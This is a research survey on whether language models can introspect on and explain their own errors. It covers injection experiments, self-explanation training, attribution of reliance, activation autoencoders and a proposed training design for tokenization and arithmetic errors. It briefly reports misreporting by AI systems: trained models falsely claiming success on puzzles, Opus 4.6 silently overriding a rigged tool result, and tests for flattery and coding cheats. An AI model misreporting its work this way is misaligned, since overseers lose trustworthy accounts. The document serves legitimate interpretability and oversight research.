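*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injections into a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, made "yes" more likely by almost exactly the same amount whether the question was about injected thoughts or was a factual question whose correct answer is no (r = 0.999). Lindsey found no such bias in Opus 4.1, so each model has to be checked for it. However, *IFT* also reports that models with 2 to 3 billion parameters could identify which sentence the experimenter had disturbed.

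Ferrara (2026) reached a much more negative result in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, after altering the activations of eight open models of up to 15 billion parameters while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions and asking them whether anything had changed. Their answers separated real alterations from sham ones with an AUC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing. The information was available, since linear probes detected the alterations with 75% and 95.8% accuracy in the two models for which Ferrara had calibrated the strength, and a model trained to report them did so almost perfectly. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer every time, but its stated confidence was lower after real alterations (AUC 0.647). *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found much the same with an injected "pain" state. The state changed the model's behaviour, and the model could learn to name it through training,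 but ordinary questions almost never produced more reports than the controls did.

Ferrara's models were similar in size to those that located injections more than 40% of the time. The results most likely differ because the localization study chose the concepts and strengths each model handled best and told the model what to look for. Ferrara's conditions are closer to those of someone questioning a model about an ordinary error, although even there the experimenter disturbed the network on purpose.

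Both sides now largely accept that some models, under favourable conditions, report injections that nobody could infer from the text, but they disagree about what to call it. A report meets Lindsey's criteria if it depends on the internal state in the right way, even if the mechanism is shallow. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the network represents its state as a state, such as a signal of abnormal processing that generalizes across kinds of abnormality and that the model also uses to hedge or correct itself. The circuits found so far could be part of that kind of self-monitoring or of a simple anomaly detector.

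### Knowledge of content and knowledge of process

For structural errors, this dispute matters less than what the tests measure. A model that reports "bread" has some access to the content of its activations, but explaining a wrong sum requires access to the process that produced it: the model computed a carry, the carry was wrong, and this changed the digit. A model could be good at detecting planted concepts without having any access to that process. Claude 3.5 Haiku falsely reported that it carried the 1 when adding 36+59, and nothing in the injection experiments suggests that a model that does well on them would have described its process more accurately.

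The nearest thing to a test of process knowledge is a method that Dillon Plunkett and colleagues introduced in 2025. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) extended it in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, training Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 invented characters. One of these, Gregor Samsa, buys washing machines and gives particular weights to noise, price and other features. The researchers drew the weights at random and never stated them, so the model couldn't infer them from general knowledge. In separate conversations, they asked the model to state the weights. Early in training, its choices already followed the intended weights closely (a correlation of 0.82), but the weights it stated had little to do with its choices (0.25). Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

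Atkinson and colleagues then estimated how much each component of the added training contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately, compared with 0.08 in 32 matched models that chose equally well but reported badly. Accurate reports therefore seem to draw partly on the same stored information as the choices. This overlap is better evidence of access to internal states than a correct answer alone, and an investigator could look for the same overlap between adding and explaining a sum. But weights encode lasting dispositions, and Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that a model might look up a stored fact about its preferences without observing any particular decision. A dropped carry happens in a single run, so the model has no stored fact about it to look up.

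Accurate reports about a single run can also mislead. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report a particular neuron's activity at a particular word. The reports were accurate on new text, but when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value, the reports often failed to follow it, and for neurons in late layers they were mostly no more accurate than chance. The models had learned to predict the neuron's activity from other signals that usually accompany it, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass. A model could report carries in the same way, because the digits of 77778+22222 make it obvious that a chain of carries is needed. Its reports would match the measured cause on most sums but would not depend on whether the carry had gone wrong.

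A test of process knowledge could borrow the design of the localization experiments. An investigator would keep the same wrong sum in the text, disturb the carry information for a different column in each run, and ask the model which column went wrong. Given what Rubin and colleagues found, success might only mean that the model can locate a disturbance. A harder version would disturb either the carry or the column's own digit sum, at the same place and strength, and ask the model which one was disturbed. None of the studies described here did this.

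A model has some information about tokenization that a human reader lacks, because it receives token IDs and the reader sees letters. An investigator with an open model could enter "strawberry" as two tokens in some runs and as ten in others, and ask how the word was split. If the answers match the split, the model is using information that isn't in the visible text. But that information is about its input, and wouldn't show whether the split caused it to miscount the r's or a late layer favoured "two" however the word was split.

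A model can't have privileged access to text that never reached it, because its activations are the same as if that text had never existed. If it correctly says its input was cut off, it has inferred or guessed this. A passage that reached the model but had too little effect does leave a trace in the activations. Afendulev and colleagues found that models can draw on stored activations to report whether an answer came from a document. This makes access to such a trace plausible, but the researchers didn't test passages that a model had failed to use.

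The observer comparison doesn't require access to the network, so it also works for closed models. The investigator collects errors whose causes are already known from interventions, gives the transcripts to the best available outside model, and scores both models' explanations with balanced accuracy. If the model being tested scores 70% on its own errors and the observer scores 68%, general knowledge and the visible text account for nearly all of its success. The most informative errors look the same in the transcript but have different causes. For example, two miscounts may both end in "two", but spelling out the letters corrects only one of them. An observer has little evidence to tell such errors apart, so a model that reliably did so would be using something other than what it has read about tokenization.

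## Training models to describe their own computations

When Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1 in 36+59, it was probably repeating what it had learned from text about how people add, and that text had no connection with what Haiku's own network does. Researchers have since tried to create that connection by measuring something about a model's computation or behaviour, turning the measurement into a sentence, and training a model to produce that sentence when asked. The training fails if the measurements are poor. It can also appear to work when the model has only learned to predict the measurements, without observing anything inside itself.

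### Labels from interpretability tools

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer three types of question about a network. Existing tools can answer all of them:

- What does a feature respond to? The question supplies a direction in the network's activations, and the answer describes the text in which that direction is active, for example "city names".
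- What happens if an activation changes? While the network reads "Paris is the capital of", the researchers overwrite its activations at one word with ones from "Rome is the capital of". The answer states whether the predicted word changes, and to what. This technique is called activation patching.
- What happens if part of the input is removed? The network answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "Hint: B", then answers it again without the hint. The answer states whether its choice changes, and to what.

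If T(M, q) is the tool's answer to question q about network M, training minimizes

loss = −(average over questions q) log P(explainer writes T(M, q) | q)

which makes the explainer more likely to write what the tool found. The network M, called the target, stays frozen. The explainer is a copy of it or a different model, and only the explainer's weights change. A "self-explanation" here is therefore a trained copy's description of the original. Someone could use the copy to investigate the original's errors, but would have to test separately whether it can explain its own.

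For the first type of question, the target model was Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers took features from a public collection of already described features and held some out for testing. A language model judged how well each new description matched the existing one. Whole activations from web text have no existing descriptions, so the researchers scored each new description by how well it predicted where the network would show similar activity.

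| Explainer | Held-out features, judge's score | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (copy of the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without this training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The nearest-neighbours method copies the description of the most similar feature in the training set. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached a judge's score of about 54, which is 71% of its final score and slightly below the 58.5 that nearest neighbours achieved with all of them. Llama was already ahead of nearest neighbours on the other measures.

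The copy's lead over Qwen and the larger Llama seems to come mostly from representing things as numbers in a similar way to the target, though Li and colleagues interpret it as privileged access. Every explainer receives the vector it has to describe as part of its input. The target's two close relatives did as well as the copy on held-out features, and they have no more access to the target's state than Qwen does. Llama models of the target's size have similar representations, while Qwen and the 70-billion-parameter Llama need an extra layer to translate the vector. When the researchers trained that layer in advance to align the two models' activations, the larger Llama's score rose from 63.9 to 74.1. On whole activations, even the untrained Llama-3.1-8B did twice as well as the trained Qwen, although the Llama model had the advantage of five attempts.

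For the other two types of question, the target was Qwen3-8B, and a trained copy of it again did best. It predicted the full outcome of patching 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a trained Llama-3.1-8B. For removed hints, the figures were 83.4% and 58.1%. Untrained Qwen scored 5.0% on patching and 8.9% on removed hints. It predicted a changed answer in only 8.6% of the hint cases, but removing the hint changed the answer in about half of them.

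The hint result is harder to attribute to a shared number format, because the explainer works from the text. But a copy of Qwen could work out how it would answer without the hint and compare that with the answer given with the hint, much like the self-simulation that Binder and colleagues describe. It would then correctly report that the hint mattered without any access to how the hint changed the answer.

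The labels are another weakness. When the researchers examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero, they attributed only about 28% to real mistakes by the explainer and 43.5% to poor labels. For example, one feature responds to phrases such as "rather than" but is officially labeled as concerning computational or algorithmic processes. The explainer correctly described it as responding to comparisons and contrasts.

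### Reporting the weights behind a decision

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used labels that they had made themselves. Theirs is the method of invented characters with random, unstated weights that Atkinson and colleagues later extended. Macbeth, for example, is shopping for a condo. Every option has five attributes, such as ceiling height, each with a weight between −100 and 100, and Macbeth picks the option with the higher score:

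score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

where a₁ to a₅ are the option's attributes and w₁ to w₅ the character's weights. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each of 100 characters. They then estimated the weights that the models were really using from thousands of new choices, and compared these with the weights that the models reported.

The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01 for the original models, which had not learned the characters' choices, so common sense about condos can't explain the result. A second round of training gave the models the correct weights for half the characters as examples of good reports. The correlations for the other half then rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation the researchers cite for people describing their own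 choices is about 0.80.

The training also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had not instilled. The models made choices on behalf of 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, using whatever they already assumed about them. Training raised the correlation between reported and actual weights from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result is more useful, because developers want true reports about behaviour that nobody deliberately trained. It is also less certain, because the experiment compared each model only with its own earlier reports. Another model with the same common sense might have guessed Jean Valjean's taste in cereal equally well, and part of the gain could come from learning to express common sense as numbers between −100 and 100.

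Plunkett and colleagues studied only how models weigh attributes, and did not test whether the models were introspecting. Some causes of structural errors resemble these weights, though. For example, the Qwen and Gemma models that answered "1" to almost every letter-counting question had a lasting tendency, which researchers could measure from many answers and ask the models about in a separate conversation.

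### Matching stated reliance to a removal test

Zhou and colleagues produced both scores and training data from their test of whether a suggested answer had influenced a model. In their training method, CREDIT, the model answers a question that comes with a suggestion and ends its reply with a line beginning "RELIED ON:". The researchers rewrite only that line, so that it names the suggestion if the test found it influential and reads "none" if not, and then fine-tune the model on the corrected reply. This requires no human labeling.

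Besides users' suggestions, the training covered retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. On new questions with users' suggestions, all four models improved:

| Model | Balanced accuracy, before → after | Omissions | False attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49% → 86% | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80% → 90% | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60% → 87% | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% |
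| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62% → 85% | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% |

Training Qwen3-8B on the same lines in shuffled order left it at 50%, so the gain came from the labels, not from practice with the format. Training it to acknowledge the suggestion in its chain of thought brought its reasoning to 74%, but the final answer, which the user reads, stayed at 50%.

These scores somewhat overstate the models' ability. A rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two agree would score 76–89%, because models rarely give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced them. Attribution is harder when the answer agrees with the suggestion but the model might have given it anyway. In those cases, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 49% to 77%, and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's rose from 64% to 74%. A model could achieve this improvement by estimating whether it would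 have known the answer on its own, without noticing any effect of the suggestion. Zhou and colleagues say that they have shown accurate attribution, not introspection.

Training on a single source made attributions to other sources worse. When Qwen3-8B was trained only on users' suggestions, its score on tool outputs fell from 72% to 53%, because it had learned to name either a user's suggestion or no source. When it was trained on all four sources, its score on tool outputs reached 84%. It improved on two sources absent from the training data, from 51% to 75% for question metadata and from 68% to 79% for claims of expertise. Its score on notes in the system prompt hardly improved (62% to 63%).

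Models often draft the "RELIED ON" line while reasoning. As a side effect, the training raised the share of these cases in which the final line contradicted the draft from 2% to 26%. A final line that is right more often than the reasoning behind it is useful to a reader, but it suggests that the model has partly learned to write that line as a separate skill.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, looked at a different kind of transfer. Their models, Tulu-2 7B and 13B, classified short texts, for instance as positive or negative, and then explained the label in one of three styles. They named the most important word, blanked it out, or changed the text so that the label would flip. To find the right word, the researchers blanked out each word in turn and measured

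influence of a word = P(label | text) − P(label | text without the word)

Researchers trained two language models to use the word that most influenced their label when explaining it. An explanation counted as faithful if the edit it implied changed the model's label. On a sentiment dataset, the share of word-naming explanations that were faithful rose from 12% to 30% in the smaller model and from 14% to about 26% in the larger one. When the larger model explained its label by rewriting the text, the share rose from 30% to 60%. Training the models on the correct labels for the texts made their explanations little or no more faithful.

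Even the constructed explanations for the smaller model passed this test only 34% of the time. Many labels don't depend on any single word, so an explanation can name the most influential word and still fail. The improvement wasn't universal. For news topics, the smaller model's score for naming a word fell from 25% to 20%.

Doi and colleagues found that training in one style of explanation also improved the other two. For example, a model trained only to name the word that supported its label became better at editing the text to change the label. The damage from narrow training in CREDIT may not conflict with this result, because CREDIT varied the source of influence, such as a tool output or a user's suggestion, while all three of Doi and colleagues' styles concern the influence of words in the text. A model may learn to express one kind of cause in several ways more easily than it learns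 to recognize a new kind. If so, training on tokenization errors would improve explanations of tokenization in any wording but might make the model worse at recognizing a dropped carry.

### Locating a planted disturbance

A report about a single run needs a label for something that exists only while the model is running. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* solves this by creating the state it asks about. The researchers show a small Llama model ten numbered sentences, inject a concept vector while it reads one of them, and train it to give that sentence's number:

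loss = −log P(number of the disturbed sentence | prompt)

Averaged over many layers and injection strengths, accuracy for the 1-billion-parameter model rose from 9.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, to 60.6%. It rose from 14.4% to 34.7% for the 3-billion model and from 16.8% to 28.3% for the 8-billion model. The two larger models had already scored 100% at their best settings before training, so training mainly extended an existing ability to more layers and strengths. Varying the injection layer during training was important, since the smallest model reached only 28.2% when the researchers kept the layer fixed. Training it on vectors of random noise helped very little.

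The paper reports that the skill transferred to a task the models weren't trained on, deciding which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. Accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2% for one trained version of the smallest model. But guessing gives 50%, so on average the model may only have stopped being systematically wrong. Its 100% accuracy at one combination of layer and strengths is more impressive, though that is the best result from many combinations.

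Rubin and colleagues found that even a network with random weights carries some trace of where an injection happened, so this training may teach a model to read out a trace that was already there. That would be valuable if ordinary errors left similar traces, but the researchers haven't tested the trained models on natural disturbances. The task also doesn't ask what the injection caused, so a model that can answer "sentence 4" hasn't explained any behaviour.

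### Admitting an error and naming its cause

Developers also train models to admit when they have failed, which is a different skill from explaining the failure. Suppose a model has to make 41 from the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 7, using each once, and it answers (2 + 3) × 7 + 5, which equals 40. To admit the error, the model only has to evaluate its expression and compare the result with 41. But the expression doesn't show why the model wrote it. The model may have multiplied 5 by 7 and got 36, lost track of the target, or run out of attempts and offered something close. Telling these apart requires interventions or access to the model's internal computations. A developer can reward truthful admissions using a program that checks the answer, but a model could earn that reward every time while blaming tokenization for every failure, whatever the actual cause.

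Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, used puzzles of this kind to study what happens to a model's admissions of failure when training doesn't reward them. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on examples to report failed attempts, then used reinforcement learning to reward it only for solving puzzles. They ran this second stage 20 times. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. The standard deviation was 3.9 times as large for admissions as for solving. Some of the unadmitted failures were false claims of success, which made up 9–28% of all failures, depending on the run.

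Tiny differences were enough to cause this. Splitting the same training batches differently, which changes only the rounding of numbers, moved the admission rate between 19% and 85%. In another test, the researchers restarted training ten times from the same halfway point, changing only the random draws that followed. The ten resulting models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures, the widest spread in eight such tests. An investigator therefore can't assume that a retrained model will admit its errors as readily as the last one did, even if it solves as many problems.

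Whether the models admitted a failure depended on formatting as well as on recognizing the failure. Admissions in the training examples began after a blank line, and inserting one after a failed attempt made the models admit failure more often and more consistently. Adding a message that a checker had found the attempt incorrect didn't make them any more consistent. Feng and colleagues can't tell whether a model that didn't admit failure had missed its error or noticed it without reporting it.

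When models were trained to say "Thanks for the question" without any rule for when to say it, the phrase appeared in anywhere from 0% to 90% of replies after reinforcement learning. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to say it, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. This suggests admissions would be more stable if the training specified them directly. Penalizing the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed attempts also reduced the variation, but the small models then solved fewer puzzles.

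OpenAI's work on "confessions", by Manas Joglekar and colleagues (December 2025), rewards such reports. Zhou and colleagues describe the confession as something the model writes after its answer, and Feng and colleagues class it as an explicitly rewarded channel for reporting. Rewarding admissions alone would be risky because Llama-3.3-70B sometimes confesses to traits nobody trained into it, so training must also penalize false confessions. Rewarding a model for naming the right cause would require measuring the cause of each error, which checking the answer doesn't do.

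### Turning activations into text

All these methods need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by using two modified copies of the target model. The first, called the verbalizer, receives an activation vector h and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original vector. Training minimizes the distance between the two vectors:

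loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where V(h) is the description and R turns it back into a vector. A description that omits much of what the vector encodes should make it harder to rebuild. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received such vectors as input, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries of the text that produced each activation. At that point the reconstruction captures 30–40% of the variation between activations, and after the main training 60–80%.

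The descriptions have some causal connection with what the model does. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit", the rhyme the model was about to use. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made related edits, turned both versions of the description back into vectors, and added the difference between the vectors to the model's activations. In about half the attempts, the model no longer ended the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes.

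A separate reader can also find things that the model doesn't report when asked directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge the native language of an essay's author, the period of a book and the age of a blogger. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so this gap may be specific to weaker models.

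The descriptions also contain many false details. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about specific details, and that true claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They could check only claims about the input text, so nobody knows how often the claims about a model's thinking are false.

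The loss doesn't require a description to be true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the English text takes the place of the compressed code in an ordinary autoencoder. The text only has to let the reconstructor find the right vector, and a false but related detail may help. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training made the descriptions more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also added unsupported details. Chen's alternative, which trains the verbalizer on the whole range of activations that would fit a description, kept the gains and limited the growth in unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing instead added a short final phase in which another model rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. This made the descriptions more accurate, but when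 they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a verbalizer trained for one model also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it. This could help with errors that come from training, such as Opus 4.6's habit of writing 48 after calculating 24, because the same verbalizer could describe the model's activations before and after the training that caused the habit.

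### Tests on actual errors

None of these studies trained a model on errors that interventions had traced to a token split, a failed carry or missing context. The closest case to a diagnosed arithmetic error comes from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the model a simple arithmetic problem and told it to use a code tool. They had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

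The descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, the kind of graph that revealed Haiku's two paths for 36+59. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed a feature on the tool's output for numbers ending in 92. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only where the model wrote its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. This is a single case, and the explanation came from a separate verbalizer, not from the model's own answer to a question.

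Bazzani and Mossing tested descriptions on mathematics more broadly. Qwen3-8B answered competition problems with a number and no written reasoning, and a description counted as a success if it mentioned a plausible technique for the problem, such as Vieta's formula. But the model may not have used that technique. For example, a description of Haiku's activations that mentioned carrying the 1 would have passed this test.

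Their test with misleading hints is stricter, because it compares the description with a measured cause. Qwen3-8B was given 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the correct option, and then one with the square beside a wrong option. When it got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the misleading square and reran the question to see whether the square had caused the error. A judge had to tell from a description of the model's activations at that square whether the hint had influenced the answer. Performance improved over the first 100 rounds of training and then levelled off. Using several layers, adding information from earlier tokens and rewarding true claims didn't help, though these changes improved most of the other scores.

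Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done if the prompt had been different. They cite Karvonen and colleagues, who tried to predict whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour and found that several methods of reading activations, including this one, did no better than reading the transcript. An intervention measures this kind of difference. If the activations from a single run don't contain that information, a model can't learn to read it from them, however good its training labels are. It has to infer the difference from experience of similar errors.

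## Building and testing a training set for structural errors

No published study seems to have trained a model to attribute its own tokenization, arithmetic or context errors to causes measured through interventions. Doing so requires combining methods that researchers have so far tested only separately. The design described here is one untested way to combine them.

The closest existing work looks for odd behaviour of any kind. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) sample 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and a strong model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flags anything unexpected. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour recurs. In one example from a follow-up post, *Training models to predict and explain their in the wild*, a Gemma model kept misreading the range of a simple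 function. When the agent renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error nearly disappeared, so the misleading names were probably the cause.

The post describes two ways to train models on thousands of such cases. Some models learned to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change their behaviour, while others learned to write a full explanation, along with experiments that would support it. Training on predictions improved both Qwen models tested, even on planted hints, which the training didn't target. Training on explanations noticeably improved only the larger model's score on hints, from 0.59 to 0.68. A training set for structural errors should therefore probably include predictions, which can be checked by rerunning the model, as well as explanations.

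### Labelling each error

The developer starts with one fixed version of a model and asks it to count letters, do sums and answer questions about long files, with tools and written reasoning switched off. Only errors that recur in most reruns are worth labelling, because chance plays a large part in rarer ones.

For each suspected cause, the developer makes the change that should remove it and measures the drop in the error rate. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) cautions that such a drop doesn't reveal the only root cause, because the parts of a system interact. The label should therefore record the size of each effect, and one error can have two causes. Each kind of task needs at least two candidates that can produce the same wrong answer:

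| Task | Causes to tell apart | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | The token split, or a late layer that favours small numbers | Enter the word as single letters; suppress the late layer's push |
| Adding | A failed carry, or a wrong digit sum within a column | Copy in the carry, or the digit sum, from a correct run |
| Answering from a long file | A passage that never arrived, or one that the model received but failed to use | Restore the passage; shorten the text around it |

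One workable rule is to name a cause only if intervening on it lowers the error rate by at least 40 percentage points more than a control edit of similar size. With 50 runs per condition, chance could produce a difference of about 20 points. Testing two candidate causes takes 250 runs per error (50 normal, 100 with interventions and 100 with controls), so 5,000 errors take 1.25 million runs. That is a lot, but each run produces only a number or a few words.

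For some errors, no candidate cause will meet this rule. These errors should stay in the training set with the label "cause unknown", because dropping them would teach the model that every error has a cause on the list. There could be many, since Venkatesh found that removing a late block often changed a wrong count without correcting it. An agent like the one Karvonen and colleagues use could look for causes missing from the list. They report that Qwen3.5-397B ran successful investigations at less than a tenth of the cost of Opus. But their agent edits only the prompt, so it couldn't tell a failed carry from a wrong digit sum.

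### Keeping the task from giving the cause away

If the labels attribute every miscount to tokenization and every wrong sum to a carry, the model can name the cause just by recognizing the task. It could score 100% on new errors of the same kinds without learning what caused any of them. Each kind of task therefore needs a balanced mix of causes. For example, half the miscounts could come from tokenization and half from a late layer that favours small numbers.

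Subtler clues can remain. Ait Hou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B did far worse on lists of 11, 13 or 15 items than on lists with an even number of items, so a list's length alone may be a strong clue to why the model miscounted it. The developer can pair each miscount with one that has a different cause but the same word length, true count and wrong answer. Before training the model, the developer should also train a simple classifier to predict the labels from the text alone. If the classifier is right 95% of the time, no score on the set can be good evidence of whether the model has access to its own states.

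If tokenization causes nine in ten miscounts, a model trained on a set balanced across causes will attribute miscounts to tokenization too rarely. A second test set with the natural mix of causes would reveal this.

The training data should also leave out whole families of error. A random split might put "strawberry" in the training set and "raspberry" in the test set, and success would then be weak evidence that the model generalizes. It is better to train on letter counts and addition and to test on letter positions, list counting and multiplication. The training data could also omit one cause, such as a truncated file, to show whether training on some causes makes the model overlook others, as it did in Zhou and colleagues' work on suggestions and tool outputs.

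A developer who keeps adjusting the design until the test results look good has in effect trained on the test set. Eftekharizadeh guards against this by permanently assigning each question to a development, selection or test set. Eftekharizadeh builds the method on the development set, settles the remaining choices on the selection set, and then analyses the test set once.

### Pairs with the same text

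Even after balancing, the text will contain some clues to the cause. Pairing runs that have identical visible text, including the same question and wrong answer, but different internal causes removes all of these clues. Only a model with access to its own state then has any basis for explaining the two errors differently.

One kind of pair uses the same string split into different tokens. In the first run, the model receives "strawberry" as its usual tokens and, because of the split, answers "two" when asked how many r's the word contains. In the second, it receives the word as ten single letters, which would normally lead it to answer "three", but the experimenter pushes a late layer towards "two" until the model gives that answer. The correct explanation is tokenization in the first run and a bias in the late layer in the second.

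*Say Anything but This* (Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee, 2026) argues that models sometimes treat two ways of splitting a word into tokens as two different words. In over 11,000 trials, the researchers told open models to replace bracketed words in news articles. Sometimes a model wrote the same word again in different tokens, for example "unbelievable" as un/bel/ievable where the article had a single token. The researchers conclude that the model took this for a real replacement. But a model that failed to replace the word, and happened to write it with an unusual split, would produce the same output. The researchers also didn't ask models to report how a word was split.

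Addition allows a similar pair of runs. The correct answer to 347+415 is 762. In one run, the experimenter disables the components that pass the carry to the tens column, and the model answers 752. In the other, the carry is intact, but the experimenter alters the tens neurons so that 4+1 comes out as 4, and the model again answers 752. Researchers must be able to disturb carries and digit sums separately to do this, and so far they have only partly separated the two.

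The experimenter should end the disturbance before asking for an explanation, because otherwise it could directly alter the explanation's wording. The experimenter must also keep the activations stored during the answer, since resending the text would make the network recompute them without the disturbance. Both runs need disturbances of similar size. Rubin and colleagues could locate a strong disturbance better than chance from activations 256 tokens later, even in networks with random weights, so a model might succeed merely by detecting that one run was unusual. In the strawberry pair, the first run therefore needs a disturbance of the same size that leaves the answer unchanged.

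General knowledge can't help an observer who has only the text. Suppose the observer blames tokenization with probability p. The text is the same in both runs, so p is too, and

P(both explanations right) = p(1 − p) ≤ 1/4

A model that explains both runs correctly in clearly more than 25% of pairs is using information from outside the text. Such pairs can't be built for text that never reached the model, because that text leaves no trace in the model.

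### Calculating what access adds

Pairs can show whether a model has access to the cause of an error, but not how much that access helps it explain ordinary errors. In an invented example, a model names the right cause for 40% of 1,000 held-out errors before training and 75% afterwards. Another model trained on the same labels explains the first model's errors with 74% accuracy, and a classifier that receives only the input reaches 72%.

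advantage over the other model = 75 − 74 = 1 point

advantage over the classifier = 75 − 72 = 3 points

Training added 35 points, bringing the score to 75. At most 3 of those 75 points are due to the model's access to its own state, and that figure assumes that everything the classifier missed required such access. The other model got 2 of those 3 points without access to the first model's state, so 1 point is a better estimate.

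Even that point may be due to chance. If exactly one of the two models is right on 150 of the 1,000 errors, the 95% margin on the difference is 1.96 × √150 / 1,000, or 2.4 points. A 1-point margin would require nearly 6,000 errors. The calculation also measures only what access adds beyond the text. A model with access might show no benefit from it where the text already points to the right cause, so the pairs are the more decisive test.

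Real experiments of this kind have produced conflicting results. In a follow-up post to Karvonen and colleagues' work, Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict Qwen3-8B's behaviour as well as Qwen predicted its own, and Qwen did equally well on Llama. Both did about as well as Claude Opus reading the transcripts. Binder and colleagues had also found that models had no advantage in predicting how hints would affect their own behaviour, but Li and colleagues did find one with the same two models. The post doesn't explain the difference.

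*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) provides the strongest evidence for introspective access. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about itself in a separate role, the observer, using answers checked against its actual behaviour. The observer's average AUC was 0.907 on five tests, including ones for flattery and cheating on coding tasks. Two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647, but another outside model scored 0.828 from the transcripts alone without this training, so the self-advantage is closer to 0.08. When the observer and the outside model GLM-5.3 reasoned before answering, they scored almost the same (0.823 and 0.822). None of the five tests required identifying the cause of a structural error.

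Training a probe on the model's activations is also worthwhile, because it can show whether they contain any information about the error that the model could report. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) started with three-digit additions and used activations to predict, with over 90% accuracy, whether a model's answer was right. Some of that accuracy may come from recognizing hard sums, which a classifier could do from the digits alone, and a signal that an answer is wrong doesn't necessarily contain the reason.

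Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, looked for the step at which a group of AI agents had gone wrong. On the shorter transcripts, Qwen2.5-7B named the right step at most 14% of the time, while a probe on its activations found it 48% of the time. They call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. But only the probe had learned from labelled transcripts, so the gap probably overstates how much information the model had but didn't report. If a probe can't beat a classifier that reads only the text, training the model to report on its activations is unlikely to work.

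### How training can go wrong

The model may just learn to give better-sounding explanations without learning what caused its errors. In the follow-up post, other models read the trained models' explanations and predicted how various edits to the prompt would change the results. The explanations helped weaker predictors but made stronger ones, including Opus 4.8, less accurate than they were with the transcript alone. Zhou and colleagues used a control that could be adapted here. Training a copy of the model with the causes shuffled would show whether the labels taught the model anything about causes.

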